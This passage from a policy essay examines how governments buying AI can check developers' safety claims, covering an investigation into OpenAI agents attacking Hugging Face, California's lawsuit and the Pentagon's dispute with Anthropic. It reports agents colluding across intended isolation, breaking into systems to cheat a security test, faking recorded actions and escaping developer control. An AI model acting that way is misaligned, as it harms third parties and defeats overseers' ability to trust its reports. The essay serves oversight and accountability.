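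With this access, Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents a security test in which many of the tasks were impossible. The agents' reasoning suggests that they attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. No customer could have learned this by using OpenAI's products, and even a security expert at Hugging Face would have seen what the agents did but not why.

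The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimate that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 can't show much more than that, because even if they had traced all 100, the 3/*n* rule would allow up to 3% of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board, or about 1,900, to be missing. But few factory auditors have a comparable way to test whether a manager has handed over all the time sheets.

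Agents faked some of the recorded actions in at least 96 transcripts, usually as small experiments. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale faking but can't rule it out. They also had too much material to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. An auditor who relied on a factory's own interpreter would have a similar problem. The researchers found errors in the model's work and think it may have described the agents too charitably.

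The investigation left out most of what a government buyer would want to know. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models were involved, what they did and why. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, whether similar incidents had happened before, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

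OpenAI could remove any private information from the published account, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators report that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings (OpenAI). A buyer who read that METR had investigated the incident could easily assume, wrongly, that METR had approved OpenAI's repairs.

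The Decoder reports that METR has called for a more systematic process, in which AI companies would log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally using independent researchers. An agency could put this in a contract by requiring the developer, after any serious incident, to let an outside investigator choose the dates and questions.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over many of the questions the investigators had agreed to leave out. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, tested dangerous models in an environment it should have known was flawed, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out.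 Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

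According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those cases may have been minor, and other developers might report similar numbers if required to count them. But OpenAI's customers could not have learned the figure from a product test.

The attorney general says he had trouble getting even this much. He had sent OpenAI subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) and complains that it answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his accusation that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is only his side of the dispute, but if it is accurate, a welfare ministry that has only a contract shouldn't expect a developer to be more forthcoming.

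A lawsuit gives the state stronger powers to investigate. Each side can normally demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. Bonta could therefore find out what OpenAI's managers knew before the attack, which the voluntary investigation was not allowed to examine. But the case can take years, the judge may keep much of the evidence secret, and the state sued only after the harm happened.

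### Compared with a factory audit

METR did not take payment from OpenAI, so it had less reason to please the company than an auditor hired by a factory. OpenAI did give it free use of a model, worth about $400,000, but only to do the analysis. This arrangement may not last. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House in September 2026 to have independent audits. They have since promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the industry will be using the same arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

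Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, companies to use standard contract terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient firm, and people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. These rules would help, but Gujarat's auditors also had to follow independence rules. A central fund that assigns and pays the auditors would probably help more.

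Factory auditors and AI evaluators both tend to work within a scope someone else sets. Wijk and colleagues at least listed what they left out, so a careful reader won't be misled about OpenAI's safeguards the way a reader of the Rana Plaza audit could have been misled about the building. Evaluators should still be able to follow the evidence beyond the original questions, as an accountant who finds one forged invoice will look for others.

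AI evaluators have published more than most factory auditors, whose reports often go only to the supplier and its customers. But developers still decide which confidential facts become public. Brundage and colleagues propose a redacted report for outsiders and a full one for the developer's board and, in some cases, regulators. A government buying a model for sensitive work should ask for the full report, or at least send someone with the right clearance to read it at the developer's office.

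AI auditors clearly have fewer standards to work from. An engineer inspecting a fire exit knows how wide it should be, but no settled rule specifies how hard an evaluator must try to get dangerous advice out of a model. The White House deadlines make this worse, because the companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December but don't have to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls until the end of January. Nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" those controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the agreement. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

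Staff at AI companies can probably speak more freely than most garment workers, since they are well paid and can find other jobs. Some current and former OpenAI employees have warned publicly about losing control of AI. But many employees own shares in their company and have signed confidentiality agreements. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to certain officials or managers. It doesn't give them the same protection if they tell a private auditor or a foreign ministry. An agency could ask the developer to promise in the contract not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions and to allow interviews without managers present.

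Safe interviews can reveal only what workers know, and this limit matters more in AI than in clothing. Workers at Rana Plaza had seen the cracks in the building before it collapsed. Fortune (2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI knew the agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening. An evaluator could have interviewed every employee that weekend without learning of the attack.

AI evaluators have some large advantages over factory auditors. They can study a handful of developers instead of thousands of factories. Computers can record every step an agent takes, whereas a factory auditor sees a day or two of work. An evaluator can also repeat an old test if the developer has kept the model. To check a developer's monitoring, an evaluator can have a harmless agent break a rule and see how long the developer takes to notice. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test,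 and agents can tamper with the records, as some of OpenAI's did, so an evaluator should insist on logs that the agents can't access.

### Who can check which claim

A ministry comparing vendors can sort their promises by who can check them. In the table, an insider-access evaluator is independent and can see the developer's models, records, staff and security systems, roughly as Brundage and colleagues propose for level 2. "Not yet by anyone" means an evaluator might find evidence against the claim but could not confirm it.

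| The developer's claim | Who can check it | How, and what remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes few mistakes on the agency's work | Buyer | Test it on the agency's own cases; very rare mistakes may not appear |
| The developer has published safety results for the version on offer | Buyer | Compare the version and date in the system card; proving that the model is identical takes insider access |
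| Tests for dangerous capabilities came before release | Insider-access evaluator | Compare test logs with release records, including any internal release |
| The safeguards stop most attempts at misuse | Insider-access evaluator | Have experts attack them repeatedly; someone may later find a new method |
| The developer followed its safety framework | Insider-access evaluator | Compare its promises with files, minutes and interviews; vague promises are hard to judge |
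| Ordinary criminals could not steal the model's weights | Insider-access evaluator | Check permissions and attempt a theft; repeat after major changes |
| The developer monitors its internal use of AI | Insider-access evaluator | Stage harmless violations and see whether staff notice; agents may find gaps the test missed |
| A foreign intelligence service could not steal the weights | Not yet by anyone | A failed test attack says little about a better-funded attacker |
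| The model lacks a dangerous capability, however skilfully someone uses it | Not yet by anyone | Better methods or tools may bring out abilities that testers missed |
| The developer knows of every serious incident involving its agents | Not yet by anyone | Searching the logs can reveal more incidents but can't prove that none remain |
| The model will behave safely when nobody is watching | Not yet by anyone | Tests and recorded reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out |

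## Would governments have the power and the will to act on what they find?

An evaluator who discovers that a developer skipped a safety test usually can't make the developer run it. A government customer can insist on the test, stop using the model or buy from another developer. Whether the developer complies depends on how much it wants the government's business and whether it expects the government to act. The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence so far on both points.

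### What the contracts are worth

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed the dispute. Spread evenly, the full amount would have brought Anthropic $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. At that rate, the full $200 million is little more than one day's revenue.

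Civilian agencies have had even less money to withhold. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google and xAI soon offered theirs for less than 50 cents. An agency can't pressure a developer by withholding a dollar. The developers probably hope to charge more once staff rely on their models, so an agency should ask for safety terms before it accepts such an offer.

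This comparison leaves out several things developers want from governments. Agencies also pay for models indirectly, through cloud providers and defence contractors. Government approval can also help developers sell to other customers. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which might reassure a bank worried about security. Developers also want to stay on good terms with a government that can regulate them, investigate them and restrict their exports.

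The dispute gives a rough idea of what all this is worth. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers had told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic was seeking the court's protection, so its estimate may be high. In March, it was on course for almost $20 billion in yearly revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*, so even a loss of $2 billion would have been serious. The company still refused the government's terms. Its revenue then grew quickly, but the court suspended the measures within a month, so this growth doesn't prove they would have done little harm.

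Most of this power came from frightening Anthropic's other customers. A welfare ministry can't do that, and the California court has held that the Pentagon acted illegally when it tried. An ordinary agency's leverage is much closer to the 0.15%.

### Few suppliers and the cost of switching

The agency also needs another supplier, and only a few companies make frontier models. Fewer still can do classified work, which requires the kind of vetting Anthropic went through. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has called the department's reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department now wants several models.

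How long an agency takes to stop using a model depends on how deeply it has built the model into its work. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon had six months to stop using it. Contractors had built Claude into products such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses in its operations. On 10 September, more than six months after the order, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would move by the end of the month.

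So even the Pentagon, with its huge budget and a presidential order, needed about seven months. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had good reason to describe the change as a success. Contractors were less happy, and their trade associations told the California court that members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

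A welfare ministry that changed models would have to repeat its tests on old claims, rewrite its instructions to the model, retrain caseworkers and get a new security approval. It may not know everywhere it uses the old model. Three days after the president's order, the US health department asked its staff to identify their dependence on Claude. An agency should list its uses of a model when it signs the contract, and keep a second model tested and ready.

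Having several suppliers helps less when they all have the same weakness. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because competitors were willing to work on terms the Pentagon accepted. A government looking for much better safety practices might not find a supplier that has them, since the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index was Anthropic's C+.

### Models without a supplier

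With an open-weight model, the agency may have no supplier to pressure. It can download the weights and run them on its own computers under a public licence, which typically disclaims responsibility for what the model does. The developer may not know that the agency uses the model, and loses no money if the agency stops.

The agency gains some control in return. Nobody can cut off the agency's access to the model or change it without the agency's knowledge, and the agency can test the same version for as long as it likes. Claimants' files can stay on government computers. If the model wrongly suggests refusing certain claims, the agency can retrain it without asking anyone.

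But the agency also takes over work that a developer would otherwise do, such as adding safeguards, watching for misuse and repairing faults. If it pays a company to host or adapt the model, it can write those duties into the contract. The host can promise to test the model and monitor its use, but not that the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Neither the agency nor the host can reduce the danger to the wider public, because anyone can keep a copy of the published weights.

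An agency should therefore do most of its due diligence on an open-weight model before adopting it. If the developer published no test results for dangerous capabilities, the agency could pay for independent tests or share the cost with other agencies. Those tests would show whether the agency's own staff could misuse the model. The developer might also be more careful with its next release because of the results, but the agency couldn't require this.

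### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025, while they were discussing a wider rollout, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

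Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Michael. He wrote that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He said the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and wasn't questioning the military's expertise. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

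Pentagon officials denied that the dispute was about autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. They argued, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), that a private company can't dictate how the government uses technology in warfare, and that all the government's uses would be lawful. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company's permission.

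The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, made a broader argument in a court brief. It argued that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it does not intend to sabotage anything. This argument is strong whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two limits, because nobody elected Anthropic and another company might impose conditions for much worse reasons.

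On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

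The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. His formal decision of 3 March was narrower. It barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's sensitive systems, directly or through a contractor.

### Two courts, two answers

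The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law firm Jones Walker says that she made her earlier order permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

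Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. The law at issue covers sabotage by "an adversary", and she concluded that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. A day after the formal decision, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different vendor.

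The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case refers to manipulation by "any person", so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build its limits into a future model.

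The two courts drew different conclusions from similar facts. One refusal concerned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked with the government to solve the problem. The judges in Washington cared more that a refusal had happened at all. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. However, as the government conceded in California, other companies' models are black boxes too.

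Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) recounts that, on free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what it said. The judges relied on the order of events, since the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic through years of its campaigning for AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion.

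On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements show it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, but the court had not decided by 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, while other agencies can buy from the company.

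### Does the buyer want stricter safeguards?

In this dispute the supplier wanted tighter limits than the buyer, which reverses the usual picture of a careful buyer pushing a careless supplier. The Pentagon would answer that the law already protects people and that it intends to obey the law. But under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights even where national law requires less of them, and Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind.

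The disagreement may also have been narrower than it looked. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater", but he was talking about a competitor, and the public can't easily judge who is right. If the Pentagon did accept real limits from OpenAI, the dispute with Anthropic was perhaps more about who interprets the limits, or about the public argument itself.

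A government's will to demand safeguards probably depends on who would be harmed. It has strong reasons to want developers to guard their models against theft and keep them from helping terrorists, because those harms threaten the government too. It has less reason to limit surveillance or weapons that it wants to use itself. A purchasing agency could therefore sign a contract with strict safeguards against biological weapons but weak protections for privacy.

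National security exemptions make this worse. The Council of Europe's treaty and the White House memorandum on buying AI both contain them, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the EU's AI Act has one for defence. Governments have good reasons to keep military plans secret, but they can do so without making the army the only judge of its own purchases. A state has a duty to protect people from abuse, but as a customer it also wants the product to do what it asks. Where the two conflict, a body that doesn't use the model should do the checking. For classified purchases, this could be a parliamentary committee or an inspector general with security clearance.

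### From a correction plan to exclusion

An agency that finds a problem has several options between ignoring it and banning the developer, but it can use them only if it has prepared for them.

| Response | When it fits | What the agency needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | The developer left a group out of its tests or reported results late | A deadline and an official who will check the outcome |
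| Limits on use | The model does one task badly | A way to switch off that task and keep the rest |
| Suspension | The model may be seriously harming people | Staff or a second model to take over |
| Termination | The developer can't or won't fix a serious fault | Usable copies of the data and a tested replacement |
| Exclusion | The developer lied about safety or keeps breaking its promises | Evidence and a fair procedure that will survive a lawsuit |

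The strongest response isn't always best for the people affected. The welfare ministry in the earlier example decides nearly 4,000 claims a week. If an update makes the model wrongly suggest refusing another 2% of them, and caseworkers catch half of these mistakes, about 40 more people a week lose money they are owed. The ministry could suspend the model under a right like the one in the American clause. But if caseworkers then fell behind by 1,000 claims a week, many more people would wait for their money. The ministry would probably do better to stop the model from suggesting refusals and let it keep summarising files, provided the summaries are accurate.

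In three days, the Pentagon went from negotiating to imposing nearly the harshest measure available. Both laws it used require the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures" aren't reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which of these measures the Pentagon had considered. It could have bought from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

A government that wanted to exclude a developer for hiding a dangerous test result should learn from this by telling the developer what it found, giving it time to answer, and basing the decision on what the developer did, not on what its executives said in interviews. The Washington ruling might help, because the judges accepted that a government may refuse to deal with a company over a contract term it considers essential, and an audit right could be such a term. But the same reasoning would let another administration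 exclude a developer for keeping its safeguards.

### When leaving is the last resort

In human rights due diligence, a buyer normally tries to improve a supplier before leaving it. Leaving ends the buyer's leverage and can hurt the people the buyer meant to protect, as Meta's break with Sama hurt workers in Kenya. The OECD accepts leaving in some cases, such as when a harm can't be remedied or when a supplier doesn't act immediately on a severe one.

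The rule suits an agency that discovers poor conditions among a developer's data labellers. The labellers need better pay and safer work, and would gain nothing if the developer lost the contract and cut their jobs. The rule works less well when the agency discovers that a model is dangerous. Switching to another model doesn't put vulnerable workers out of a job in the same way, and the agency gives up little leverage by leaving.

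An agency should end its contract with a developer only as a last resort, but it can stop using a model before then. If a model is giving claimants dangerous advice, the agency should switch it off the same day, even if it has never raised the problem with the developer. It can keep the contract, with its audit rights and reporting duties, while the developer looks for the cause.

A dangerous capability is harder to deal with because switching off the agency's copy leaves everyone else's running. The agency could reasonably remain a customer if the developer has admitted the danger, restricted the model and let outsiders check the fixes. If the model crossed a threshold in the developer's own safety framework and the developer released it without the promised safeguards, the agency should at least refuse to buy the next version.

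Leaving can also make the public less safe. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at finding weaknesses for defenders to repair. In April 2026, after the order to stop using Anthropic's products, the company was briefing American agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. An agency in that position might do best to keep the model for a small team under tight controls and stop all other use.

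### Remedy for people outside the contract

A claimant who loses benefits because of a model's mistake can usually appeal to the agency and then to a tribunal or court. Depending on the country, they may also be able to complain to an ombudsman or a data protection authority. A big advantage over suing the developer is that the claimant has to show only that the decision was wrong, not why the model failed.

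Appeals work much less well when the same fault affects thousands of people who don't know about it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a crude automated calculation rather than AI, wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion in debts from more than 400,000 people. Many paid because they assumed the government's figures were correct. The government agreed to cancel or refund the debts only in 2020, after some people had gone to court.

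The claimant normally has no rights under the agency's contract with the vendor. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let public clinics sue drug companies for charging more than their agreements with the government allowed, even though the price limits were meant to benefit the clinics. In England, a 1999 law lets outsiders enforce a contract term if the contract says they may, but companies routinely exclude this right. An agency that wants claimants to have such rights has to ask the vendor for them expressly.

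The contract could give claimants a right to information by requiring the vendor to keep records of what the model did in each case and to release them within, say, 30 days of a complaint. It could also require the vendor to help the agency find other people affected by the same fault. And it could set aside part of the price in a fund for people the model harms, so that compensation wouldn't depend on first settling whether the agency or the vendor was to blame.

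Vendors would resist unlimited liability to millions of strangers, and those that accepted it would charge for the risk. A capped fund is more realistic. Individual claimants would struggle to enforce even a good contract, so the contract could let an organisation that represents them take the vendor to arbitration, as unions could under the Bangladesh Accord. The agency should remain responsible for paying people what it owes them, even if it cannot recover the money from the vendor.

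Civilians harmed in a military operation abroad are much less likely to get a remedy. They may never learn that the military used a model to help choose the target, and courts in their own country usually can't hear a case against a foreign state. A contract won't remove these obstacles, but it could require the vendor and the military to keep records that an independent investigator with security clearance can examine.

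### Buying together

Agencies would have more leverage if they bought together. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. One government spending $100 million a year would supply about 0.15% of that, while 40 governments each spending that amount would supply about 6%. A developer would notice losing 6% of its revenue, particularly if a competitor gained it.

But joint buying doesn't remove the shortage of suppliers. In 2020 and 2021, the European Commission negotiated purchases of Covid-19 vaccines for all 27 EU countries. Even so, the manufacturers got governments to promise to cover some of their liability. An EU court ruled in 2024 that the Commission had kept too much of the contracts secret. Governments in a hurry to get the newest model could make similar concessions. If they all chose the same developer, its failures would also affect all of them.

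Governments could instead agree on minimum terms but keep buying separately. Each contract might require the same test results, the same incident reports and the same right to send an auditor. Developers would benefit because they could prepare the evidence once instead of answering 40 different questionnaires. Small vendors might find the terms expensive to meet, so the strictest ones should apply only to the most capable models. Agreement would take time, and the governments least interested in safety could hold out for weaker terms.

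Shared terms can also lower standards. In January 2026, before the break with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This common term, backed by one of the world's largest buyers, was meant to remove developers' restrictions. Governments that agree on minimum terms should therefore leave each developer free to keep stricter safeguards, and should let people outside the defence and purchasing departments help write the terms.
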